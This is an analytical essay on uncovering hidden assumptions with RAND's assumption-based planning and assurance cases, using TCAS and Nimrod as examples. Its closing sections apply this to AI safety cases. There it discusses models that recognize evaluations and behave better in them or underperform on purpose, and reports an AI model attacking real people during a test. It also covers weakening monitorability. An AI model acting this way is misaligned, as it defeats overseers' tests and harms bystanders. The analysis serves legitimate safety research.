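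James Dewar and Morlie Levin began developing ABP at RAND in 1987, as Dewar recalls in the preface to a 2002 book on the method. The US Army was then trying to plan 30 years ahead by extending current trends, in an exercise called Army 21. ABP takes an existing plan and looks for weak conditions that the plan depends on. Step 1 lists the plan's assumptions, and Step 2 identifies those that could fail. The other three steps, which concern warning signs, protection and preparation, use the results of the first two.

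Every assumption on that list is both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force a significant change of plan. (The RAND team called such assumptions "important" in its early reports.) An assumption is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could break it within the period the planners are considering.

### From a choice to its conditions

The easiest text to analyze has the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that." But planners usually describe the world in one chapter and their actions in another, so the analyst has to infer which actions depend on which expectations about the world.

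Dewar and colleagues advise starting with sentences that express a choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations." An army could stress defense instead, so its planners must expect conditions that favor attack, and the analyst can ask what those conditions are. The analyst can learn much less from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers," because no army would choose to produce bad ones.

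The RAND team saw how much this matters when they applied ABP to a ranked list of equipment improvements that the Army would want if money were no object. They got only very general assumptions, because the list prepared the Army for almost anything. They concluded that the list would be ready for ABP only after budget limits had forced the Army to choose. In engineering, too, an analyst should find more assumptions about the world in a decision to fit one sensor instead of two than in a requirement to be safe in all weather.

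The designers of TCAS, for instance, chose to use the transponders that aircraft already carried. Asking ABP's question about this decision leads to two assumptions. The first, which was listed, is that other aircraft have working transponders. The second, which was not listed and proved false over Brazil, is that TCAS and air traffic control will not fail from the same cause, though this assumption is easy to identify after the accident.

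The plan is the main source, but analysts should also read speeches, testimony and the studies that came before it, attend meetings, and interview the people who wrote it. Dewar and colleagues prefer to start from a plan rather than from current operations. Operations tend to mix old plans with improvised adjustments, so the reasons behind them are harder to recover. Recent events may also have already overturned one of the old assumptions, which makes it hard for people to reconstruct the old set. Safety analysts often have to start from operations anyway, because the system they are studying has been running for years.

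Marshall (2011), in *The Joker Is Wild*, an article on military planning by a retired brigadier general, finds implicit assumptions by asking what each task in an order requires. In his example, the evacuation of US citizens from a foreign country, troops are to secure the embassy, gather people at collection points and take them to a safe haven. Those tasks can succeed only if the evacuees can reach the collection points, the safe haven is available, and there are enough ships and aircraft. If the planners intend to hire some of the aircraft, the last assumption may hold in a peaceful evacuation and fail in a violent one.

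### Showing that an unwritten assumption is there

An analyst can quote an explicit assumption directly from a plan, but has to build what Dewar and colleagues call a "weight-of-evidence" argument to claim that the plan depends on an unstated one.

Their main example comes from the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, the Army document in which they found 23 assumptions. It is a September 1990 draft describing how the Army would fight about 15 years later. The RAND team argued that it rested on the assumption "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective." They expected this claim to be controversial. To support it, they had to go through the documents and note each way the concept relied on the weapons working, how it would suffer if they did not, and the lack of any discussion of what to do in that case. Such an omission is good evidence that a plan depends on an assumption, but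 the fallback may be written down somewhere else, so the analyst also has to ask the planners.

The RAND team could do that because the developers had paused between drafts and were available for interviews. The analysts collected about two dozen assumptions from the documents, discussed them with the developers, and agreed on a final list of 15 explicit and eight implicit ones. Requiring agreement keeps analysts from attributing to a plan assumptions that it does not need, but it also gives the developers a say over which of the assumptions they had overlooked go on the list.

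To decide which assumptions are load-bearing, the analyst negates each one and asks whether the plan would have to change. If the long-range weapons did not work, the concept would be in serious trouble, so that assumption is load-bearing. Another assumption was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to do so, but the concept would stay the same if the Army fought alone in some conflict, so this assumption is not load-bearing.

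Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample. Looking back, they judged that only the implicit ones in that sample were arguably important. Little would have changed if the assumptions that planners had written down had failed, such as the assumption that the Army would conduct joint operations with the other services. A likely reason is that people who recognize a dangerous assumption tend to change the plan so that it no longer depends on it. The result is suggestive, but it gives little reason to expect the same split elsewhere, because the method's inventors were judging nine items they had picked themselves.

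The team also cared mainly about assumptions over which the Army had little or no control, unlike "We will prefer nonlinear operations," which was on the list but describes the Army's own behavior. With that restriction, a load-bearing assumption in ABP is very close to what safety engineers need, which is a condition on the outside world that the design requires.

### Techniques for finding what nobody wrote down

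In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the service's concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. The concept was still unfinished, so Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, added a preliminary step called *rationalizing* the plan. They rewrote it as a series of links, each with an assumption, a "therefore" and an action, and then looked for loose ends:

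| What the analyst finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A stated assumption with an action that responds to it | The link is sound, but the assumption still needs testing |
| A stated assumption with no action, or only a weak one | The planners still have a decision to make |
| An action with no stated assumption | An implicit assumption probably lies behind the action |

The last row matters most for finding unwritten assumptions, because organizations rarely take expensive actions for no reason. If a company plans a large factory without predicting growth in demand, its managers may be assuming that spare capacity will deter competitors. This example comes from Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an anonymous summary of Dewar's book.

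Lessonist also describes a cruder technique, searching the plan for the words "will" and "must." "Competition will be brutal" is a prediction phrased as a fact. "The logistics system must handle increased volume" expresses a belief about what the organization can do. Lessonist exaggerates in calling every "will" a load-bearing assumption, since many would fail the negation test. But the search takes minutes, and an engineer could run it on a specification, where "the operator will" often introduces something that the software cannot enforce. The search finds only assumptions that somebody wrote down, so it cannot replace rationalizing.

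Planning also creates new assumptions. In an example from Dewar's 2002 book, a company learns that a competitor is about to make the same product more cheaply, and responds by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The project stretches its finances, so the company depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. Its original survey of threats could not have included this dependence, which did not exist until the company chose its response. The TCAS designers created an assumption in the same way when they let pilots switch off resolution advisories. An analyst who reads a plan only before its last changes will miss any assumptions those changes create.

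Fresh readers help with all of these. Dewar recommends giving people the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the team could think of, which tempts them to add something that seems obvious to them. He writes that some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way. In the Force XXI study, Dewar and colleagues first checked their implicit assumptions with the people who wrote and maintained the concept, then sent the full set to planners across the Army. The planners suggested many more, even though the team had read the documents closely and included the method's inventor. Some of these additions may not have been real assumptions, since the RAND team wanted the concept's developers to confirm that Force XXI depended on them.

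### Which assumptions could fail, and how

Step 2 begins by setting the furthest date that the planners will consider, which Dewar and colleagues call the *planning time horizon*. Without one, every assumption is vulnerable, because almost anything can change eventually. The designers of TCAS had a horizon when they assumed that air traffic would not exceed a certain density for 20 years.

The planners then list *elements of change*, which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly come about before the horizon, and relate to the organization and its plans. People easily misjudge what relates to them. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch, decided it was a curiosity outside their profession, and lost their dominance of the market to Japanese firms.

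The planning horizon for Army 21 was 25 to 30 years away. The team gathered elements of change through a Delphi exercise, a survey in which experts answer separately and then reconsider after seeing one another's answers. Each expert had to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting.

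The team asked the experts only for questions, so they did not have to predict the future. People asked for predictions tend to extrapolate from the present, whereas someone limited to ten questions has to decide which facts would matter most. In the second round, the experts read everyone's questions and wrote ten again. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the Army's concept. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers on a fellowship, so the exercise could easily have missed whatever people at RAND did not worry about.

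The team then looked for questions whose answers could break an assumption, and carried four pairs forward:

| Assumption | Expert's question |
|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policy? |
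| The new concept will cover most of what the Army does | Has the Army taken on more domestic missions? |
| US long-range weapons will be militarily effective | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? |

Dewar and colleagues say they had no systematic procedure for making these pairs and call it a "think hard" part of the method. STPA helps an analyst more here because the control structure shows where information can go wrong. ABP works better when the threat is a change in the wider world, such as a new kind of weapon, which may not appear in any diagram of the present system.

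Each assumption can fail in several ways, and the planners should record all of them. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, because the host countries asked the troops to leave, or because American voters wanted them home. It actually failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause. In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, Iley and Bil criticize ABP for having no explicit step that identifies why an assumption might prove false. They misread ABP, since Step 2 consists mainly of recording how each assumption could fail.

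Step 1 requires detailed knowledge of the organization, but Dewar and colleagues think it is almost better to bring in outsiders for Step 2.

### Plausible or probable?

RAND's rule of thumb is that one plausible change is enough to make an assumption vulnerable, and no estimate of how likely the change is is needed. Leveson adopts this rule for safety engineering, arguing in part that such estimates are poor. When different groups have calculated the risk of the same system, their results have differed widely, and major accidents have happened in systems for which earlier calculations gave odds of one in a billion or less. There is also no sound way to estimate the chance that operators will change their habits.

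Leveson also argues that asking "how likely?" leads to biased answers. People judge an event unlikely when they can't easily think of a way for it to happen, and they tend to stop searching once they find one cause. Asking whether and how an assumption could fail makes them look for a mechanism instead.

Leveson's most persuasive argument is about the consequences of misjudging a failure. If engineers wrongly call a failure possible, the assumption stays on a list and somebody checks it now and then, which takes little effort. If they wrongly call it too unlikely to matter, they drop the assumption early in development and nobody considers it again until the first accident. At Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami struck in 2011, the sea wall was built to withstand likely events, which Leveson considers reasonable. In a worst-case analysis, engineers would also have considered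 how to keep a breach of the wall from cutting off all power.

Leveson's two categories, possible and impossible, separate few assumptions because almost nothing is impossible. A meteorite could hit an aircraft, for example. She sets that case aside because it has never happened and nothing has changed to make it more of a danger, but those are reasons to think it improbable, not impossible. She concedes that one could reasonably call plausibility a stand-in for likelihood. The problem is worse for assumptions about people, because a pilot or a manager could do nearly anything. If every load-bearing assumption also counts as vulnerable, Step 2 does not narrow the list.

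RAND's own method also uses probability. When the list of vulnerable assumptions is too long, Dewar and colleagues advise cutting it by risk, roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by the probability that it will fail before the horizon. They also warn that such a cut could have excluded the disappearance of the Soviet threat from consideration. Marshall uses probability from the start, grading each assumption on a five-color scale for how likely it is to be correct and how critical it is. He also grades sensitivity, meaning how much the outcome shifts when conditions change a little. An evacuation plan might cope with somewhat more evacuees than expected but not with the loss of its safe haven, and planners can judge this without estimating the probability of either.

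Leveson's argument holds for deciding what stays on the record, but it does not settle what a team with limited time should work on first. That choice is hard to make without some judgment of likelihood. A team can reduce the risk of relying on these judgments by writing down the mechanism beside each one, so that a later reader can tell whether the reason for thinking it unlikely still applies.

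### Long lists, politics and gaps

Dewar and colleagues set no limit on the number of assumptions, though they consider 2,000 clearly too many. To shorten the list, they suggest requiring a larger change to count as significant in the negation test. They would rather not make these cuts until Step 2 has removed what it can, and they want the organization's leaders involved, because dropping an assumption also drops the options that would have followed from it.

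Failures can also occur together, which makes the problem much larger. If M different failures are possible, there are 2^M − 1 ways for one or more of them to occur. The four pairs from Army 21 give 15 combinations, and 23 pairs would give more than eight million. No team could examine them all, so RAND treats each failure alone unless somebody can show that a particular combination matters. However, accidents often involve several false assumptions at once, as the collision over Überlingen did.

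Politics also affects the list, since people disagree about what is important and some have a stake in the answer. Dewar and colleagues think politics can help as well as harm. In the 1920s the Army's bureaucracy restricted the study of tank warfare, and officers with political skill kept it alive. A list compiled without regard to politics gives critics like these officers something definite to argue about. But it will not bring a suppressed assumption into the open if the planners refuse to discuss it, and an analyst who depends on their cooperation, as the RAND team did, has little power to insist.

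The authors acknowledge that it is "not possible to know when you have them all." They recommend repeating the process so that the list grows with each planning cycle, and they consider missing an assumption less serious than failing to work on the most important ones already found. That is sensible for a 30-year plan that the Army will revise many times, but less reassuring for an aircraft, where a missed assumption can kill people before anyone repeats the analysis.

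### Two shorter methods

Intelligence analysts use a similar procedure called the key-assumptions check. In the version described in the US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts write down their current judgment, list the stated and unstated premises that must be true for it to hold, and ask why each must be true and when it might not be. The primer's example is the 2002 search for the Washington-area snipers, in which investigators too readily accepted that they were looking for a white man in a white van. The check resembles Step 1 of ABP but starts from a conclusion instead of a plan. It is quicker because it has no set time horizon or separate list of changes, but it relies more on what the analysts already doubt.

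A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, doesn't require a document. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and each person writes down reasons why. Because everyone has been told to find fault, people can mention worries that would otherwise seem disloyal, so the exercise is well suited to finding suppressed assumptions. Someone still has to work out which assumption each cause of failure would break and which part of the plan depends on it.

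### Evidence that ABP works

Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Following one plan over time would not prove it either, unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and they call ABP a success by that measure. This measure is weak because planners might enjoy an exercise that leaves their worst assumptions untouched.

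By 2002 all four US military services, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company had used ABP. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and one began before the company had finished. Dewar's other case is the assumption about long-range weapons. Identifying it led the Army to state in its doctrine that keeping its lead in such weapons was important, but by 2002 the lead looked more secure than before, so there had been no failure to prevent. The two cases show that the method can find assumptions that experienced planners had overlooked, but not that it finds more than the same people would have found in the same time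 by other means.

Researchers outside RAND have not filled that gap. In *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control*, a 2016 conference paper from the Swedish Defence University, Rydmark found no systematically tested technique for assessing assumptions in military command. He cites a 2011 study by Brehmer and Thunholm in which military staffs did not replan in time, even after receiving information that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held. Rydmark suggests that the staffs may have failed to notice that the reports contradicted the plan because they lacked an adequate technique for assessing their assumptions.

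## Recording and challenging assumptions in an assurance case

An STPA or a round of ABP gives the analyst a list of assumptions. An assurance case links each assumption to the step of reasoning that needs it, so a critic can challenge it there and see how much of the safety argument would fail if it were false, which the list alone does not show.

### A fragment of a case

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a diagram, often in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A *claim*, or "goal" in GSN, is a statement that is either true or false. An *argument*, or "strategy," is the reasoning by which several smaller claims support a larger one. *Evidence*, or a "solution," is a test result, calculation or record that supports a claim directly. *Context* defines where a claim applies and what its terms mean. An *assumption*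 is a statement that the engineers accept without support.

A simplified fragment for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, could look like this:

| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | TCAS warns the crew in time of every aircraft on a collision course | (top) |
| C1 | Context | Airspace where the rules require transponders; closing speeds up to 1,200 knots | G1 |
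| St1 | Argument | A timely warning takes detection and then a correct calculation | G1 |
| G2 | Claim | TCAS detects every aircraft within range | St1 |
| G3 | Claim | TCAS correctly calculates when to warn | St1 |
| A1 | Assumption | All aircraft have operating transponders | G2 |
| Sn1 | Evidence | Flight tests against other aircraft | G2 |
| Sn2 | Evidence | Simulated encounters | G3 |

Each claim here has an argument or evidence beneath it. Assumption A1 has neither, because GSN reserves the assumption symbol for statements deliberately left unsupported. When the business jet's transponder stopped over Brazil in 2006, both A1 and G1 became false. The flight tests and simulations were still sound, so a reader checking the evidence would have found nothing wrong.

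Assurance 2.0, a stricter method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, explicitly defines assumptions. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe an assumption as a claim that has no supporting argument of its own but is specially marked and justified. Their software gives every assumption the value "true" when it works out which claims hold.

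Every assurance case has to leave some assumptions unsupported. An author could turn A1 into a claim and support it with enforcement records, but those records would rest on further assumptions, for instance that inspectors check a fair sample of aircraft. However, an author who has run out of time to prove a claim can rename it an assumption, and the claims above it then count as proved. An auditor with access to earlier drafts can look for assumptions that used to be claims.

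### What a usable entry contains

A one-sentence assumption gives nobody enough to act on. A usable entry also needs an owner, evidence, a scope, an expiry condition and a list of the claims that depend on it. For A1 these might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The national aviation authority, which enforces the transponder rule |
| Evidence | Counts of aircraft that show up on basic radar but send no transponder reply |
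| Scope | Airspace where the rule applies, for the whole of each flight |
| Expiry condition | The authority admits drones without transponders, or the count passes an agreed level |
| Dependent claims | G2 and G1, and any claim that TCAS is independent of air traffic control |

Filling in the evidence field can change the assumption. Anyone who looks for evidence that all aircraft have operating transponders will soon learn that transponders sometimes fail. A more accurate assumption would be something like "transponders seldom fail, and when one does, the crew or a controller notices within minutes." Leveson's list for TCAS did not include the assumption that someone would notice the failure within minutes.

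The owner of an assumption should be someone with the power to keep it true. Nobody can control the weather, so the owner of an assumption about rain should be whoever can stop operations when the rain gets too heavy. An expiry condition can be a date, like the 20 years in the TCAS assumption about traffic density, or an event. If it is an event, somebody has to watch for it after the system enters service. A date prompts a review even if everyone has missed the event.

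### How a doubt brings out an unrecorded assumption

These fields help only with assumptions already on the list. To find others, a critic can look for defeaters, which are stated reasons a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. The inference is usually the most productive target. The critic accepts the evidence, supposes the claim is false anyway, and asks how that could happen.

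Suppose the flight tests in Sn1 went perfectly and TCAS still misses an aircraft in service. One explanation is that every aircraft in the tests had a working transponder, which leads to A1. Another is that the tests took place in light traffic, and the unit might detect less near a busy airport, where TCAS units lower their power. This second explanation reveals that the fragment is missing an assumption about traffic density.

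As with the missing premises in W, if the claim could be false in some situation X even when the evidence is exactly as reported, the argument needs a premise that rules X out. A defeater describes X, so if the authors cannot dismiss it at once, they can use its wording to state the assumption they had been making, which is that X does not occur.

*Eliminative argumentation* builds the whole case this way. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein turned it into an assurance method. The writer of a case lists the reasons a claim could fail, such as "unless the other aircraft has no transponder," and then tries to eliminate each one.

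They express confidence as a count, so 2|3 means that the authors have eliminated two of the three doubts they identified. The count is not a probability, and it can mislead anyone who compares two cases. A lazy critic who thinks of two easy doubts and eliminates both scores 2|2, which looks more complete than a thorough critic's 40|41. Finding a new doubt also makes the score worse, even though the authors have learned something.

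### One doubt from start to finish

Assurance 2.0 keeps the ordinary positive argument and uses defeaters to test it. Each step has to be a valid deduction of this form, where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies":

sideclaim ∧ subclaims ⊃ parent claim

The *sideclaim* states the condition that makes the step valid. When authors split a claim into parts, the sideclaim is usually that there are no other parts. For St1, it would be that detection and a correct calculation are enough for a timely warning. Once this is written down, a critic can challenge it. The sideclaim is false as written, because the pilot must also have switched TCAS to the mode that gives resolution advisories.

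The conflict over Überlingen shows how a doubt would be handled. An assurance case might claim, "When two aircraft with TCAS converge, both crews fly the escape maneuvers it gives them," and cite simulator sessions as evidence. An assessor who suspects a problem can attach a doubt to the claim, even one as vague as "something is missing here." The software then counts the claim as unsupported, along with every claim above it that depends on it, so the case cannot be closed.

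The authors must now investigate the doubt. They may dismiss it as unwarranted, or they may sharpen it into a specific defeater, here "a crew may obey a controller who contradicts TCAS." They then build a smaller argument under the defeater to find out whether it is true.

The authors might *refute* the defeater. Simulator sessions in which a controller gave contrary orders and crews still followed TCAS would be good grounds for this, but sessions without such a controller would be useless. The authors can also refute a defeater by using another defeater to attack part of its argument. A refuted defeater no longer affects the case, but it stays in the file for later readers who have the same worry.

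The investigation might instead confirm the defeater, for example by showing that an airline has not trained its pilots to put TCAS first. The authors then have to *repair* the case and possibly the system too. Here they could require the training and check that airlines provide it. For other systems, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it. After the repair, the authors mark the defeater as addressed and record the original problem, because the defeater may make little sense beside the corrected argument.

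Assurance case authors can instead *accept* a confirmed defeater as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant enough. They make this judgment themselves, although accepting a doubt about whether pilots obey TCAS would have been indefensible.

The software works with three values: true, false and unsupported.

| What the authors have established | Value of the claim above |
|---|---|
| All subclaims and the sideclaim are true | True |
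| A subclaim or the sideclaim is unsupported or false | Unsupported |
| A defeater against the claim is confirmed, or nobody has investigated it | Unsupported |
| The authors have refuted the defeater or accepted it as a residual risk | Same as without the defeater |

A parent claim can be true even if one of its subclaims is false. If TCAS fails to detect some aircraft, G2 is false, but G1 could still be true if the aircraft it misses are never on a collision course. Concluding that G1 is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, so the rule marks G1 only as "unsupported." An exception is the *exact defeater*, whose claim is the negation of its target. Refuting "the system is unsafe" establishes "the system is safe," and this is how Bloomfield and colleagues fit eliminative argumentation into their scheme.

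Under these rules, an assumption counts as true, and a residual risk counts as a false defeater, because the authors marked them that way. Both deserve an auditor's attention because they are the places where a person's word, without a supporting argument, can make the top claim true.

The software also treats every step of reasoning as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over having assessors tick a box because a defeater, unlike a missing tick, records the reason for a doubt. But this makes a case nobody has challenged look exactly like one that has survived years of criticism. The auditor should therefore ask to see the refuted defeaters, and be suspicious if there are none.

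### Can anyone know that a case is indefeasible?

Rushby wants an assurance case to give *indefeasible* confidence. Its readers must be confident that the top claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change their minds. The idea comes from the philosophy of knowledge, where a justification is indefeasible if no further fact would destroy it. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time and a decent reason for it. Most philosophers deny that this is knowledge, because learning that the clock has stopped would destroy the reason.

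Nobody could establish that a real system's assurance case is indefeasible, because no amount of review can rule out a new fact that would show the case was defeasible all along. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), Rushby accepts that full knowledge would take omniscience and proposes the more realistic standard that the assessors cannot imagine any new information that would change their verdict.

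People can apply that standard, but the result depends on what the assessors can imagine. The judgments that RAND's team called ossified would pass most easily, because nobody in the organization can picture them being false. Two groups could disagree about whether the same case is indefeasible only because one had worked a night shift and could think of doubts that the other could not.

Indefeasibility is more useful as a rule of conduct. Under this rule, authors may not leave a known doubt open or weigh it against a large body of favorable evidence, and they must look for more doubts. How much the rule achieves depends on how well they look. Bloomfield and colleagues leave systematic search for a separate document, but they compare it to hazard analysis because a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. The loss scenarios from STPA and the vulnerable assumptions from ABP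 can therefore supply much of the material for the search.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, should have identified the danger.

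Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The case was accepted even though BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open.

Critics of safety cases use Nimrod as their standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this bias because an engineer asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is, whereas in hazard analysis the same engineer looks for ways it could be unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues call the concern valid. They recommend that developers deliberately raise doubts about their own case and pursue them vigorously, and that assessors raise more.

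That answer is only partly convincing for the Nimrod. Defeaters would have helped with the open hazards, because under the rules of Assurance 2.0 a single uninvestigated doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. Nobody could have presented the case as finished without first responding to each hazard. But people who believe an aircraft is safe anyway can respond very quickly, by refuting a doubt with a weak argument or accepting it as a residual risk, and they are unlikely to raise the doubts that matter in the first place. Defeaters work against this bias when someone who does not share the belief writes them and the case's authors cannot overrule that person. Engineers have also begun using language models to write defeaters, which adds a different source of criticism but not necessarily an independent one.

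There is little evidence that defeaters reduce the bias. Bloomfield and colleagues argue for defeaters with reasoning about how people think and an illustrative example. Measuring how much defeaters help would require comparing teams that used them with similar teams that did not.

### Safety cases for AI

Developers and regulators have adopted safety cases for AI systems, where assumptions are harder to state precisely. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why methods from aviation and nuclear power do not transfer unchanged. Engineers design an aircraft's software to a specification, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. An organization that builds on another company's model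 may also find that the supplier has changed it without notice.

The last of these breaks the assumption, usually safe in traditional safety cases, that the system in use is the one the assessors examined. An assumption entry would give the model's version in the scope and any update by the supplier in the expiry condition. Naming an owner is harder, because only the supplier can keep the assumption true, and the supplier may have no part in the safety case.

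Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates, each a fixed arrangement of claims, arguments and evidence that a team fills in for its own system. One type of claim is about capability, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain harmful task. Templates save work and make cases easier to compare. But any assumption a template's designers overlooked ends up in every case built from it, so a defeater found in one case is worth trying on all the others.

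Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York proposed a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their structure covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and applies to the whole system in its setting as well as the model. A case whose top claim is only about the model has no natural place to record an environment assumption, such as that a nurse will have time to check the model's advice.

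Shaun Feakins, Habli and Phillip Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of safety cases from the alignment community, the researchers who study how to make AI systems pursue their developers' intentions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they find significant limitations in how that community has borrowed from the assurance field. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. If so, critics have no definite claim to attach a defeater to.

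The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains something fairly close to a structured case. The part on misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, rests on eight numbered claims. They include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behavior, and that safeguards are likely to stop certain kinds of harm. The seventh claim is that the threat modeling is sufficient. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this is a sideclaim that Anthropic has left nothing out, and writing it down separately makes it easier for critics to challenge.

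### An assumption under attack: tests represent use

Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment partly with its alignment assessment, in which it tests how its models behave. Such an argument depends on the assumption that behavior in tests represents behavior in use. This assumption is partly about the world outside the model, because it requires that real use not differ from the tests in any way that changes the model's behavior.

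A defeater is easy to state: the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better for that reason. Its effect shows up in a measure that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for judging evidence, due to the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) ÷ P(E | ¬C) ]

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false. Let C be the claim that a model is safe in use, and E the evidence that it passed the tests. Suppose a safe model would pass with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.05. The ratio is 19 and its base-10 logarithm is about 1.3, so a pass is strong evidence of safety. Now suppose the unsafe model can recognize the tests and behaves well in them, so that it passes with probability 0.9. The ratio falls to about 1.06 and its logarithm to about 0.02, so the same test results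 now provide almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has been examining this assumption directly. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work at an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell such tests from real deployment. In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers its pre-release testing of models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure also given in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

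That is reason to keep the doubt open, but it does not confirm the defeater. A model could consider every time that it might be in a test and still behave the same. It could also raise this possibility during real work, and then raising it would not distinguish tests from use. The safety argument depends on whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

Anthropic has some evidence on that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company used tools that read a model's internal states to score transcripts of its behavioral tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the states link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema finds the disclosure confusing about how common the awareness is, and objects that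 Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how it changes behavior, for better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can assign a value to P(E | ¬C).

The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

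Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss bad behavior in a test because the model "knew" that nothing was real. Their findings support this advice, because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may do in use what it does in a test. Test awareness therefore weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones, so it would be a mistake for a safety case to use it to explain away failures while taking passes at face value.

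Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes. Under Assurance 2.0, it would have to refute this doubt, repair the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk and explain why the risk is small enough. A limitations section lets it state the doubt without doing any of these.

### An outside review that moved the weight

METR, which evaluates AI models and their developers' claims, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

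Their best guess was that the conclusion is right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

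The top claim survived, but it now depended on a different premise, which changed how long it would remain valid. An argument based on good alignment training might also hold for the next model if the training still works, but one based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, so anyone relying on METR's version has to revisit it at each release. Safeguards may not be able to compensate as that argument weakens. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK institute's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

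The argument from limited capability also depends on the assumption about tests. Tests are one of the main ways to learn what a model can do, and a model that recognized them could deliberately underperform, so Anthropic needs its claim that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely. The capability premise is still easier to check than the alignment premise, because thousands of people trying to get useful work out of a model would probably notice abilities that it didn't show in tests.

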